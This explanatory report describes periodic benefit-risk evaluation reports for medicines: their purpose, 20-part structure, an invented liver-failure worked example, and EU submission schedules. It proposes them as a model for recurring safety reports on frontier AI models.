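# Periodic Benefit-Risk Reports on Medicines as a Model for Recurring AI Safety Reports

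## What is a periodic drug safety report, and why do regulators require one?

A periodic safety update report (PSUR) is a document that a medicine's authorisation holder, the company with legal permission to sell it, sends to drug regulators on a set schedule. The company describes what it has learned about the medicine's harms since the last report, considers this alongside everything it already knew, and judges whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Since 2012 the international format has been called the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER), though the European Union still uses the old name.

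EU law requires these reports. According to *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the European Medicines Agency's guidance page for companies, assessors at the agency and at national authorities read them to check whether a medicine has new risks and whether its balance of risk and benefit has changed. The assessors can then ask for further study of an issue, or for new wording in the information that doctors and patients receive. Other officials have already examined the medicine and approved it for sale by this point, which raises the question of why it needs another review.

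### What the trials leave open

Regulators approve a medicine mostly on evidence from clinical trials, which are small. FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guideline on Clinical Safety Data Management* (1997), the US printing of the first international guideline on periodic drug safety reports, says this evidence usually covers several thousand patients at most, which makes detecting or confirming a rare reaction "particularly difficult, if not impossible". The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) was set up so that regulators and drug-industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States could agree on common technical rules.

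Clinical trials can easily miss rare side effects. Suppose a medicine causes severe liver injury in one patient out of 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that no trial patient suffers the injury is $(1 - 0.0001)^{3000}$, or about 74%. The company would need roughly 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case would prove little, since people also suffer liver injury for other reasons. Yet if a million people later take the medicine, it will injure about a hundred of them.

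Larger trials would help detect rare side effects but would not fix the other limits of trials. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), the European edition of the current guideline, notes that trials often leave out higher-risk patients and people who take other drugs for other illnesses, and that data on long-term treatment are limited. Trial staff also monitor patients more closely than ordinary doctors do, and ordinary doctors treat people of more varied ages, illnesses and genetic make-up. A trial patient whose liver function starts to change will probably have a blood test within weeks, while the same patient at home may not have one until he feels ill.

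Much of this evidence comes only from ordinary use, so regulators cannot wait for all of it before approving a medicine. They approve the medicine on the evidence available and require the company to keep reporting.

### Urgent reports and scheduled reports

The company reports through two channels, which run at different speeds.

The fast one deals with individual patients. An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a patient who took the medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. It becomes an adverse reaction when a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. If a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, regulators treat it as a suspected reaction even when the reporter has no view on the cause. The current rules are in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. The American regulator, the FDA,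 issued the same text that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). A case that is serious and unexpected should reach the regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after the company learns of it.

A reaction is "serious" if it causes death, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or has another effect that doctors judge to be similarly serious. It is "unexpected" if the local product label does not list it, or if its nature or severity does not match the label's description. A death from a known reaction counts as unexpected unless the label includes a warning that the reaction can be fatal.

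Suppose a patient taking a migraine medicine is hospitalized with liver failure, and the medicine's label doesn't mention the liver. The company's deadline for reporting the case runs from the day anyone working for it, including outside contractors, has four pieces of information: evidence of a real patient, a person reporting, a suspect medicine and a harmful event. The deadline applies even if nobody has shown that the medicine caused the harm.

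In the EU the deadlines are law, and they cover more reactions than the international minimum. Companies must report serious suspected reactions from anywhere in the world within 15 days, whether or not they were expected, and non-serious ones from the European Economic Area within 90 days. According to EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025), the agency began emailing monthly reports in September 2025 that list every late case by number. The first reports went to national authorities and the 20 companies that had submitted the most cases. Since December 2025, every organisation that submits cases has received them.

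Urgent safety information may also come from a laboratory or a foreign government. If an animal study suggests that a medicine causes cancer, the company has no patient case to report, but it should still tell regulators as soon as possible. European regulators call a problem that may need prompt action an "emerging safety issue". Examples in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) include an unexpected rise in deaths in a study and a decision by a regulator outside the EU to suspend the product. In Britain, the company must notify the regulator within three working days of establishing that an issue meets this definition, according to MHRA's *Guidance on pharmacovigilance procedures*.

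The slow channel is the scheduled report, which addresses a weakness of the fast one. According to the text that FDA printed, it is usually not possible to re-evaluate a medicine's benefits and risks on each single case, even a serious one. Twenty cases of liver failure in six months would be alarming if 5,000 people had taken the medicine, but might be no more than the ordinary rate if five million had. To tell the difference, somebody has to estimate exposure, meaning how many people used the product and for how long, and also consider the trials, published studies and earlier cases.

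A periodic report covers the data the company holds on a cut-off date called the data lock point. Interval data are those gathered since the last report, and cumulative data are all those gathered since the start. The company compares both with its reference safety information, which is its own current statement of the medicine's known risks, to see whether anything has changed. The reporting schedule is counted from the international birth date, the day any country first approved the substance. The interval between reports can change over a medicine's life.

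A company that learns of a grave new danger two months before its scheduled report is due has to disclose it at once through the urgent channel. The scheduled report serves a different purpose. *International Reporting of Periodic Drug-Safety Update Summaries* (1992), the proposal from which today's reports descend, says that "a safety update by its nature is not an alert". It was published by CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, a Geneva body through which manufacturers and regulators worked out common procedures. The current guideline, ICH's *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report (PBRER)* (2012), is firmer. Companies are not to use the report to give first notice of significant new safety information, and it is not meant as the means of detecting new safety concerns.

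If periodic reports were never meant to detect new harms, a series of reports with nothing new in them does not prove that the system failed. Practice does not fully match the guideline, though. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research that traced the first detection of many safety signals to these reports. A safety signal is information that suggests a possible new harm, or a change in a known one, and deserves investigation.

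CIOMS openly described the report's purpose as reassurance rather than detection. Regulators and manufacturers both wanted to know that someone had systematically reviewed all the pertinent data, and that the medicine's safety profile either had not changed much since the last review or had changed in ways the company had documented. The company writes the report because it is the only party with data from across countries. A national authority sees mainly its own country's cases, and CIOMS noted that some countries lacked the capacity to analyse individual foreign cases at all. The drawback is that the company also has the most money at stake, which is one reason the regulator makes its own assessment of what the company sends.

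### From PSUR to PBRER

Several governments already required periodic reports before 1992. CIOMS surveyed the nine countries whose authorities sat in its working group and found that four required routine reports on medicines already on sale. Italy required them every January and July, France twice in the first year and then annually, the United States quarterly for three years and then annually, and Germany two and five years after launch and then every five years. Germany asked for worldwide data, while Italy asked only for Italian data. Two authorities could therefore hold different but correct figures for the same medicine. The working group proposed a single report, with a narrative of no more than about ten pages, that every regulator would receive at the same time.

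ICH turned the idea into an international guideline, E2C, on 6 November 1996, and amended it in February 2003 to add clarification and flexibility. The second revision, E2C(R2), made a larger change by replacing the PSUR format with the PBRER. The steering committee approved it on 15 November 2012, and the final text is dated 17 December 2012, when a small correction was made.

The drafters gave four reasons for the change. The science and technology of drug monitoring had advanced, so that companies now submitted individual cases electronically and software could search the accumulated cases for patterns. Regulators had come to put more emphasis on planning for risks and documenting the plans. There was growing recognition that an important new risk can be meaningfully assessed only against the medicine's benefits. And the various ICH safety documents overlapped, so companies were writing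 the same things several times. The first and last reasons are largely about efficiency. Once a regulator has every serious case in a database, it presumably has less use for a periodic document built around lists of cases.

The third reason is why the word "benefit" was added to the title. Severe liver injury in one patient out of 10,000 might be acceptable in a medicine for a lethal cancer, but would probably be intolerable in a remedy for mild headaches. Readers cannot decide how to respond to that risk from a report on harms alone. Under the text in EMA's edition, a concise discussion of benefits will usually do, unless the medicine's safety or benefit-risk profile has changed significantly in the period. The drafters also asked for more emphasis on cumulative knowledge, while keeping the focus on new information.

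The EU adopted the PBRER format but still calls the report a PSUR, which EMA says is for consistency with EU legislation. A European PSUR written today therefore follows the PBRER format, while one from 2005 has a narrower focus on safety.

### Frontier models, deployment and system cards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available, so a model may lose the label as newer ones surpass it. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash, because its developer trained it on a very large body of text and other data rather than for one task. Deployment means putting the model to use. Members of the public may use it through a chat application, other companies may build it into their products, and the developer's staff may use it internally, sometimes before anyone outside can. When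 a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

A system card is written around the day of release, but the model's use and what people know about it keep changing. Users give the model tasks the testers never tried, and some look for ways around the safeguards. Other companies connect it to email accounts, databases or payment systems. The developer may change the safeguards or the software around the model without changing the product's name. Outside researchers may find abilities that the release tests did not reveal. A card that was accurate at release can therefore be a poor guide a year later. Some developers, including Anthropic with its Risk Reports, have also begun to publish recurring assessments.

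This report compares medicines with AI systems because both reach the public on evidence from a small sample of their eventual use. Since the early 1990s, drug regulators and companies have worked on addressing this problem through regular reports, with a due date, a data cut-off, an estimate of exposure and a duty to reassess the whole record each time. AI developers are now working out what their own recurring reports should contain, for a product that has no single approved use, that its maker can change overnight, and that some people will try to use for harm.

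## What must the report contain?

The report has 20 numbered parts, in the same order for every medicine. Each group of parts gives the reader information needed for the next group.

| Parts | What the company writes | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Introduction, countries of approval, safety actions, changes to the reference safety information | What the product is and what has already changed |
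| 5 | Estimated exposure and patterns of use | How many people took it, and for what |
| 6 | Summary tables of harmful events | Which harms people reported, and how often |
| 7–14 | New findings, sorted by source | What each kind of evidence adds |
| 15–16 | Signals and risks | Which harms the medicine causes or may cause |
| 17 | Benefits | How well it works in its approved uses |
| 18 | Integrated benefit-risk analysis | Whether the benefits still outweigh the risks |
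| 19 | Conclusions and actions | What the company proposes to do |
| 20 | Appendices | The reference information and full tables behind the text |

The report opens with an executive summary that includes the company's conclusion, but the numbered parts present the evidence before the company judges it. Part 6 contains counts of harmful events, which EMA's edition of the guideline bars the company from analysing there. The company starts interpreting the evidence in part 15 and gives its view of the overall balance of benefits and risks in part 18. An assessor who distrusts that view can work backwards through the safety signals to the event counts and the estimate of patient exposure.

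### Rules that apply throughout

A company has to complete every part of the report, and where it has no information, it has to say so. Otherwise, an assessor who found no section on the medical literature could not tell whether the company had searched and found nothing or had never searched. If the company writes "no new findings", an assessor who knows of a relevant study can challenge that claim.

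Each report also has to stand alone. The older rules let a company submit a short bridging document that tied several past reports together, or an update to the last one. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2)* (2015), a set of questions and answers from the ICH group formed to help companies apply the format, ended both practices. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO, 2012), an American trade association, had asked to keep the bridging documents because regulators in different countries want reports covering different intervals, and it expected companies to end up writing several full reports at once. Under the final guideline, reports with the same data lock point instead contain the same cumulative data whatever interval they cover, so the company mainly has to change the interval sections.

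Assessors compare the interval data with the cumulative data. Five reports of a rash this year mean little if there have been 400 since launch and use has stayed level, but they may mean a good deal if nobody had reported one before. The company lists the two counts side by side for suspected reactions after launch.

The amount of detail is meant to depend on what is new, so a report should be longer in a year with an important new risk than in a year with little new information. But BIO wrote in 2012 that some reports in the old format approached 11,000 pages, and that regulators kept asking for more information about them. It wanted guidance on how to write shorter ones.

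A single report covers everything a company sells that contains a given active substance, in all countries, doses and forms. The questions and answers give the example of a corticosteroid that patients inhale for asthma, spray into the nose for rhinitis, swallow for Crohn's disease and use as a suppository for ulcerative colitis. All four uses belong in one report, with subsections where they differ. Regulators may agree to separate reports in exceptional cases, such as when a substance is sold as a skin cream for one illness and a tablet for an entirely different one. Companies that sell the same substance still report separately, each on its own products. Some of these reports may be more informative than others, because the company that developed a medicine holds patient-level data from its own trials, while the maker of a generic copy may have only the published paper.

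### Sections that serve more than one document

Writing a complete record each time takes a lot of work, so the drafters divided the format into sections that companies can reuse. A company still testing an approved medicine, perhaps for a new illness, must also send regulators a development safety update report (DSUR), an annual report on the safety of a drug in clinical trials. If the two reports have the same cut-off date, much of their content can be identical: the approval status in part 2, most of parts 7 to 14, the trial exposure in part 5 and the table of serious events from trials in part 6.

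The same exposure data can go into the risk management plan, in which a company lists a medicine's known and suspected risks and the gaps in knowledge about it, and sets out how it will study and reduce them. The plan's list of risks can also become the starting list in part 16. The two lists no longer have to match, according to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), the agency's current advice to companies on preparing reports for joint EU assessment. A company may drop a well-understood risk from the plan because ordinary precautions control it, but still need to follow that risk in the periodic report.

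BIO doubted that the shared sections would save much work. It argued that the new format largely kept the structure of the old one, and that reports in the old format already took a lot of resources to produce. It also opposed aligning the two reports' dates, because the same people usually write both and would face two deadlines at once. In any case, a company that copies a section from a six-month-old report has to check that it is still true.

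### The product and its use: parts 1 to 5

In part 1 the company identifies the medicine, how it works, its approved uses and the reporting interval, and explains any information it has left out. In part 2 it lists where the medicine is on sale. In part 3 it describes significant safety actions that it or others took during the interval, such as a regulator suspending an approval, an ethics committee refusing a trial, or the company halting supply or writing to doctors. It gives the reasons where it knows them. Vague entries will not satisfy European assessors, and EMA gives "interruption of the placing on the market" as an example of one.

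Part 4 lists the changes to the reference safety information. An appendix contains the version in force at the end of the interval, so readers can see what the company currently says about the medicine worldwide. European companies must also consider whether a change to this text calls for a change to the information that EU doctors and patients receive, since the two can differ.

Readers need these facts before they see the numbers. If reports of bleeding jump in the same year that a regulator abroad warns about bleeding, publicity from the warning may have prompted some of the extra reports.

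Part 5 reports exposure to the drug, the denominator for calculating how often harms occur. For clinical trials, the company counts everyone who has received the drug, a placebo or a comparison treatment since any country first authorised a trial of the drug. For ordinary use, it estimates exposure since the last report and since launch, broken down by illness, sex, age, dose, formulation and region. It also reports what it knows about groups that trials often leave out, including children, pregnant women and patients with liver or kidney disease.

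Companies rarely know exactly how many people take their medicines, so EMA's edition ranks the measures they may use. The number of patients is best. A company without that estimate may use patient-days or prescriptions, and it may use sales, counted in doses or even tonnes, only if it lacks those too. The company explains its method and keeps to it from one report to the next. If it changes method, it must give both calculations in that report, so that a harm rate doesn't appear to fall just because the company counted patients differently.

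Companies objected to breaking down exposure by dose and demographic group. BIO considered this impractical because companies usually extrapolate such figures from large healthcare databases that may not represent all patients. It wanted to limit the requirement to registries and other settings with controlled distribution. The final guideline kept the breakdowns "where applicable". Under the later question-and-answer document, companies are expected to make reasonable efforts to provide them and, where they have no data, to explain why.

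The company also describes patterns of unapproved use, such as overdose, abuse, or doctors prescribing an epilepsy drug for migraine. Without that information, a harm that arises mainly from such use could look like a risk to everyone who takes the drug.

### Counts and findings: parts 6 to 14

The two main tables in part 6 follow different rules because they hold different kinds of evidence. The table from clinical trials includes every serious adverse event, whether or not a doctor blamed the medicine, beside the events in patients who took a placebo or another treatment. Readers can compare the rates in the two groups, so opinions on individual cases add little. The table from ordinary use has no comparison group and contains suspected reactions, mainly those that doctors and patients reported unprompted, sorted by the part of the body affected.

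Neither table describes individual patients. In its 2012 draft of the EU guidance on these reports, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, EMA tells companies not to list cases routinely because EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, already contains them.

In parts 7 to 14 the company describes its new findings according to where they came from:

- Parts 7 and 8 hold the company's own trials and its non-interventional studies, in which researchers observe ordinary treatment.
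- Part 9 covers trials by others, and also medication errors, including mistakes that harmed nobody.
- Part 10 covers laboratory and animal work, and part 11 the scientific literature.
- Part 12 summarises other periodic reports on the same substance, if any exist.
- Part 13 covers trials in which a medicine for a serious illness did not work.
- Part 14 covers what the company learned after the data lock point, while writing the report.

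Sorting findings by source lets a reader judge how strong the evidence for each one is. A randomised trial that shows more strokes on the medicine than on placebo is much stronger evidence than three letters from doctors, and a company that mixed them in one narrative could obscure the difference.

Part 13 covers a drug's failure to work, which the guideline treats as a possible risk when the illness is serious. For example, a patient with heart disease who takes an ineffective drug to prevent clots can have a heart attack that a better drug would have prevented.

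Part 14 covers information that came in after the cut-off, so that the report is less out of date when it is submitted, which may be 70 or 90 days later. The company includes only significant late cases, such as the first instance of an important reaction or a well-documented case that bears on a known concern.

### What happens to a signal: parts 15 and 16

The parts before Part 15 give the evidence but not the company's opinion of it. Part 15 is a table of the signals that the company closed during the interval or was still investigating at the end. Software may find that a drug and a symptom appear together in reports more often than expected, but this finding becomes a signal only if the company checks it and decides that it deserves further evaluation. A single well-documented case can also qualify as a signal.

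Each entry gives the date the company learned of the signal, its source, the key data, the method of evaluation, and any action taken or planned. A sample table in EMA's edition describes an imaginary company whose medicine has rash among its known risks. Within six months of approval, the company receives four reports of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. The timing is plausible in these cases, and they have no other apparent explanation. The company visits a hospital, has a dermatologist review all the cases and searches the literature. It then closes the signal, adds a warning to its reference safety information and writes to cancer doctors.

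"Closed" here means that the company has finished its evaluation, not that it has dismissed the concern. An evaluation can end in one of three ways:

- **Refuted.** The company concludes that the evidence goes against a causal link.
- **Potential risk.** There is some basis for suspecting the medicine, but too little evidence to conclude that it is the cause.
- **Identified risk.** There is adequate evidence that the medicine causes the harm.

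If the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the signal, the signal stays open, and the company evaluates it again in the next report, or sooner if the signal is serious. If that evaluation is also inconclusive, EMA decides case by case whether the company should continue, considering how serious the harm is and how many people take the medicine. If the evidence refutes the signal, the extra follow-up normally ends, provided the EU's assessors agree. New evidence can reopen the question, which then counts as a new signal.

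Part 16.2 contains the company's reasoning on each signal it closed. For reports from ordinary use, that reasoning depends heavily on timing and on what happened when the patient stopped the medicine and, in some cases, restarted it. A reaction that begins days after the first dose is more suspicious than one that begins years later. Symptoms that fade when the patient stops the medicine and return when they restart it are hard to explain unless the medicine caused them. The company may not discard a case merely because the person who reported it thought the medicine was not the cause.

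European assessors want enough detail to follow the argument. EMA's note describes evaluations in which companies mentioned deaths without explaining them, which led to a series of questions.

The other sections of part 16 put each signal in the context of the whole record. Part 16.1 lists the important risks and important gaps in knowledge as they stood when the interval began, so that readers can measure change. In part 16.3, the company assesses new information about known risks. For every important risk, part 16.4 uses all the data since the start to describe the number of cases, the exposure, the size of the risk and how precisely it is known, which patients are most vulnerable, and whether the harm is reversible or preventable.

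These sections also cover known risks that get worse. For example, a company may already list brief rises in liver enzymes (proteins that leak into the blood from damaged liver cells). If it then receives a report of liver failure, it has to treat the report as a new signal because liver failure is far more severe than the listed risk.

The 2012 draft would also have required companies to describe briefly how they look for signals. BIO called this excessive, because signal detection is an internal process, and the final guideline leaves it out. EMA now tells companies they need not include this description, since they describe their routine methods in a separate file. But a reader who has only the periodic report cannot tell whether a short list of signals comes from a safe medicine or from a careless search.

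### Checking the precautions

Part 16.5 covers whether risk minimisation measures work, such as warnings, letters to doctors, and restrictions on who may take the medicine. For example, the imaginary company in the guideline's sample plans to survey doctors six months after sending them a warning letter to see whether they read it. Such a survey measures awareness, but the company would need data on prescribing or on the harm itself to find out whether fewer patients were harmed.

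EU law recently became more explicit about these measures. A July 2025 regulation, quoted in EMA's note, requires the report to include updates on how companies have carried them out, and any findings on their effectiveness that matter to the benefit-risk balance. The company should then propose adding, changing or dropping measures. EMA particularly wants it to reconsider extra measures before generic copies reach the market, presumably because every later seller of the substance may have to carry them out too.

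### Benefits, balance and conclusions: parts 17 to 19

Part 17 is short in most reports. The company summarises the evidence of benefit as it stood at the start of the interval, adds any important new evidence, and evaluates the two together. It considers how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether patients in ordinary practice benefit as much as patients in trials did. The benefit can shrink while the known risks stay the same, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

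In part 18 the company weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks, separately for each approved use. It first describes the medical need and the alternatives, including no treatment. It then names the key benefits and key risks, since not every risk in part 16 matters much to the outcome, and explains how it weighed them and how uncertain the evidence is. The guideline excludes cost, so the company may not argue that its medicine is good value.

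In its questions and answers, EMA tells companies to count risks from every use of a medicine but benefits only from approved uses. If doctors prescribe an epilepsy drug for migraine, an unapproved use, one patient's liver injury counts as a risk but another's migraine relief does not count as a benefit. This probably makes some widely used medicines look a little worse than they are, but it prevents a company from using a safety report to build a case for a use that no regulator has examined. EMA's 2026 note follows the same principle. A European assessment of the report can lead to the removal or restriction of an approved use, but a company that wants a new use has to apply for one.

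Part 19 contains the company's conclusions and proposals, which may include new wording for the reference safety information, further studies or additional precautions. These proposals may then go into the risk management plan.

### An invented example: liver failure

In this invented example, a company sells a tablet that prevents migraine. The reference safety information lists brief rises in liver enzymes but not liver failure. Since launch, patients have used the tablet for a total of 2 million patient-years, which could mean 2 million people taking it for a year each or 4 million taking it for six months each. The background rate of liver failure, among people who do not take the tablet, is 1 case per million patient-years. The company has received 6 reports of liver failure in patients taking the tablet.

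$$
\frac{\text{reported cases}}{\text{expected cases}} = \frac{6}{2\ \text{million} \times 1\ \text{per million}} = \frac{6}{2} = 3
$$

The company has received three times as many cases as it would expect from a harmless tablet. If the tablet had no effect on the liver and every case reached the company, six or more cases would still occur by chance about 1.7% of the time. That is fairly unlikely for one type of harm, but a company that watches hundreds of types will see several such results by chance, so it has to examine the cases before it draws a conclusion.

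Comparing interval with cumulative data helps companies detect signals. At the previous data lock point, the company had 3 cases in 1.5 million patient-years, against an expected 1.5. Chance alone would produce 3 or more cases about one time in five, and the company did not treat the result as a signal. The latest one-year interval added 3 more cases in only 500,000 patient-years. Either set of 3 cases might not have drawn attention on its own.

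Next comes under-reporting. Most cases reach the company only if somebody decides to report them, and many people do not bother or do not suspect the medicine. If the company receives a share $r$ of all cases, the true number is $6/r$:

| Share of cases reported | True cases | Ratio to expected | Extra cases per million patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| One in ten | 60 | 30 | 29 |

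Nobody knows $r$ for this tablet, so the company cannot choose a row. Under-reporting also means that a reassuring ratio cannot rule out an excess of cases. If the company had received 2 reports, the expected number, there might still have been 20 cases.

Other errors can make the ratio too high. People with migraine often take a lot of paracetamol, which can destroy the liver in overdose, so their background rate may be higher than the general one. If it were 3 per million patient-years, the company would expect 6 cases, and the ratio would fall to 1. The company could exclude cases that followed an overdose, but then it would also have to remove overdoses from the background rate. Exposure is uncertain too. If the company estimated it from sales and a quarter of the tablets were never taken, true exposure would be 1.5 million patient-years, and the ratio would be 4 at the general background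 rate.

The company now addresses the finding throughout the report. Regulators already have the six cases, because the company sent them individually under the 15-day rule.

**Part 15.** The company adds a row for liver failure to the table. The row gives reports from doctors as the source, 6 cases against 2 expected as the key data, and a review of all the cases plus a literature search as the method. The company finished its review before the data lock point, so it marks the signal as closed.

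In section 16.2 the company reports that four of the six patients fell ill within three months of starting the tablet, and that none had viral hepatitis. The tablet's known effect on liver enzymes makes a link plausible, but five of the patients also took other medicines that can harm the liver, and none of the six restarted the tablet after recovering. The company therefore classifies liver failure as an important potential risk. It would probably count as an identified risk if a patient had restarted the tablet and fallen ill again. In section 16.4 the company gives the ratio of 3 with its 95% range, about 1.1 to 6.5, and states that this range reflects only chance, not under-reporting or uncertainty about the background rate.

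**Part 18.** In trials, 45 of every 100 patients on the tablet had their migraine days fall by at least half over a year, compared with 25 of every 100 on placebo. So for every million people who take it for a year, about 200,000 gain substantial relief because of the tablet. The same million would have 2 extra cases of liver failure if doctors reported every case, or 29 if they reported one in ten. Relief is far more common than liver failure, but liver failure can be fatal, while migraine relief does not save lives.

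The tablet's benefit-risk balance therefore depends heavily on the alternatives. Other medicines prevent migraine and are not under the same suspicion, so avoiding the tablet is a much smaller loss for a patient who responds to one of them than for a patient for whom they have not worked. The company concludes that the balance remains favourable for the patient without a working alternative and is in doubt for the patient who has one.

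**Part 19.** The company proposes to restrict the tablet to patients whom other treatments have not helped, and to add a warning about liver failure. Doctors would test liver enzymes before treatment and monthly for the first six months. The company also proposes a study using health records, where researchers can count cases of liver failure without relying on anyone to report them. The study would address the largest uncertainty in the example, the value of $r$.

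In part 16.5 of its next report, the company will have to show whether doctors carried out the tests. Even if they did, the tests might prevent little harm, since liver failure can develop between monthly tests.

### The dispute over the benefit section

An assessor might accept every number in that example and still disagree with the conclusion, because the company decided how much migraine relief is worth one liver failure. The main dispute over the new format's benefit section was how companies should make and explain that decision.

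In its reply to ICH's draft of February 2012, BIO complained that a document meant to structure benefit-risk reporting hardly discussed methods for doing it, though BIO did not dispute that benefits matter when judging a risk. The only advice it found was to "provide a clear explanation of the methodology and reasoning". BIO asked for more guidance, but it also said that the right method could vary with the illness, the usual treatment and the country, which makes it harder to see what a common method would look like.

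BIO also objected that a medicine's benefits vary by country, because countries approve different uses and differ in the alternatives available to patients. It asked how a company could write one evaluation for all regions, and whether a region that had not yet approved a medicine should receive the same evaluation as one that had. It also asked whether each use needed its own report.

The final guideline settled some of this. It calls for one report, with a separate evaluation for each approved use. The reference document should list the uses approved across the ICH regions, and companies can put uses approved only outside those regions in a regional appendix. BIO had criticised a sentence that described part 18 as an appraisal of the medicine "as used in clinical practice", pointing out that clinical practice varies between regions. That sentence does not appear in the final text.

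The guideline does not prescribe a method for weighing benefits against risks. Companies must make their assumptions and weighting clear, and summarise their method if it is formal and quantitative. This flexibility is arguably justified, because migraine relief and liver failure have no common unit, and a compulsory scoring formula would hide a value judgement in its weights. However, two companies with the same data can reason differently, and an assessor may struggle to compare their evaluations.

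*Implementing Benefit-Risk Assessment for the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2016), an attempt by industry authors to fill the gap, recommends a structured assessment with five components: the context of the decision; the key benefits and risks; the strengths, limitations and uncertainties of the evidence; risk management; and the overall conclusion. This gives every report the same structure and lets an assessor see where a company's argument is weak, but it doesn't tell the company how to weigh one outcome against another. Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues (2023) found large variability in whether and how companies used structured methods, despite the many tools available. Their paper, *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, concerns medicines still in development.

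European regulators have narrowed what they want from the benefit section. Under EMA's 2026 note, assessors presume that a medicine's benefit-risk balance was favourable when the reporting interval began, because regulators had already judged it so. Companies should leave out new evidence that only confirms the benefits they already knew about, and need not re-examine the original evidence in full unless something has changed. They should still analyse in detail any new evidence that a medicine does not work.

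## How often is the report due, and how does the interval change with time on the market?

A company with a new medicine usually sends a report every six months. The EU may allow ten years between reports on a substance that doctors have prescribed for decades. Regulators lengthen the interval because they expect fewer surprises from an old medicine and because they have a limited number of assessors.

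### Birth date, lock point and deadline

The international birth date is tied to the substance. Under EMA's edition of the guideline, a company that launches a new tablet in 2026 with a substance first approved in 1985 uses the 1985 birth date, whoever made the original product. For a tablet that combines two substances, the company may count from the older substance's birth date or from the first approval of the combination.

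Data lock points then fall every six months, or every multiple of six months, counted from the birth date. If one authority wants half-yearly reports and another wants yearly ones, their cut-off dates coincide once a year. The company can also ask the first authority to accept the yearly report.

The EU uses its own starting date, the EU reference date, which is when the substance was first authorised in the EU. If the United States approved a medicine some months earlier, the European and international calendars may not match. According to EMA's guidance page, a company with a new substance must say whether it wants to align the European date with the international one.

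Counting the lock point as day 0, the company has 70 calendar days to submit a report covering 12 months or less, and 90 days for one covering a longer period. If a regulator asks for a report outside the schedule, the company has 90 days unless the regulator sets a different deadline in the request. These deadlines are legally binding in the EU. EMA does not accept a late report once the assessment has begun, so a company whose upload fails for technical reasons has to contact the agency quickly.

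### The classic EU schedule

Before 2012, EU companies followed a standard schedule for most medicines, reporting every six months for two years, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that, according to *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose that the EU approves an invented drug on 1 January 2026, before any other country, and that the company starts selling it the same day. Under the classic schedule, these are its reports for the first ten years:

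| Report | Period covered | Data lock point | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1 July 2026 | 70 days | 9 September 2026 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 January 2027 | 70 days | 12 March 2027 |
| 3 | 6 months | 1 July 2027 | 70 days | 9 September 2027 |
| 4 | 6 months | 1 January 2028 | 70 days | 11 March 2028 |
| 5 | 1 year | 1 January 2029 | 70 days | 12 March 2029 |
| 6 | 1 year | 1 January 2030 | 70 days | 12 March 2030 |
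| 7 | 3 years | 1 January 2033 | 90 days | 1 April 2033 |
| 8 | 3 years | 1 January 2036 | 90 days | 31 March 2036 |

Six of the eight reports cover the first four years. The later reports are further apart, so a patient's reaction on 2 January 2030 will not appear in a periodic report until about April 2033. If the reaction is serious, the company still has to report it through the urgent channel.

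The two-year period starts when the medicine goes on sale in the EU, not when regulators approve it. An approved medicine that is not yet on sale still needs a report every six months. If the company launched the invented drug a year late, on 1 January 2027, it would have to write six half-yearly reports instead of four, and the later stages would all start a year later.

The lengthening intervals make sense if use of the drug is steady. The half-yearly report at the end of the second year then covers a quarter of all exposure since launch. At the end of the tenth year, a half-yearly report would cover only 5% and rarely change anyone's view of the drug, while a three-year report would cover 30%. But a three-year wait is much harder to defend if a million new patients start taking the drug in its eighth year, because most of the exposure may then be recent. Harms that take many years to develop,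 such as some cancers, may also appear only when the reports have become infrequent.

### The list that replaced it

Since 2012, the EU has mostly required companies to follow the EU reference dates list (EURD list), though it kept the classic schedule in law as a fallback. The list gives a reporting interval, a lock point and a submission date for each active substance or combination it covers. It puts all the companies that sell a substance in more than one EU country on the same calendar, so that regulators can review their reports in a single assessment.

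National authorities and EMA compiled the list by proposing an interval for each substance based on its known risks. They published a draft in April 2012 and gave companies two months to comment. The first official version appeared on 1 October 2012, according to EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019).

The list is legally binding and overrides both the classic schedule and any reporting interval in a medicine's own authorisation. Medicines with conditional authorisations, which the EU grants before a company has complete data, are an exception. They need a report every six months, according to guidance EMA issued to assessors in April 2026. The classic schedule still applies to medicines not on the list, such as those authorised in only one country, unless the authorisation sets a different interval.

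EMA usually updates the list every month, and a change takes effect six months after publication. Companies are responsible for checking the list. They can ask for a change, but only to protect public health, to avoid duplicate assessments or to align dates with other countries.

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), EMA's expert committee on medicine safety, advises on each interval. EU guidance gives six criteria for setting it:

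- whether there is information on risks or benefits that could affect public health;
- whether the product is new, with little safety information, or under additional monitoring;
- whether the product has changed significantly, for example through a new use, form or route of administration that exposes more patients;
- whether vulnerable or poorly studied patients, such as children or pregnant women, are likely to take it;
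- whether there is a potential for misuse, medication errors, overdose or dependency;
- how large the safety database is and how many people have taken the product.

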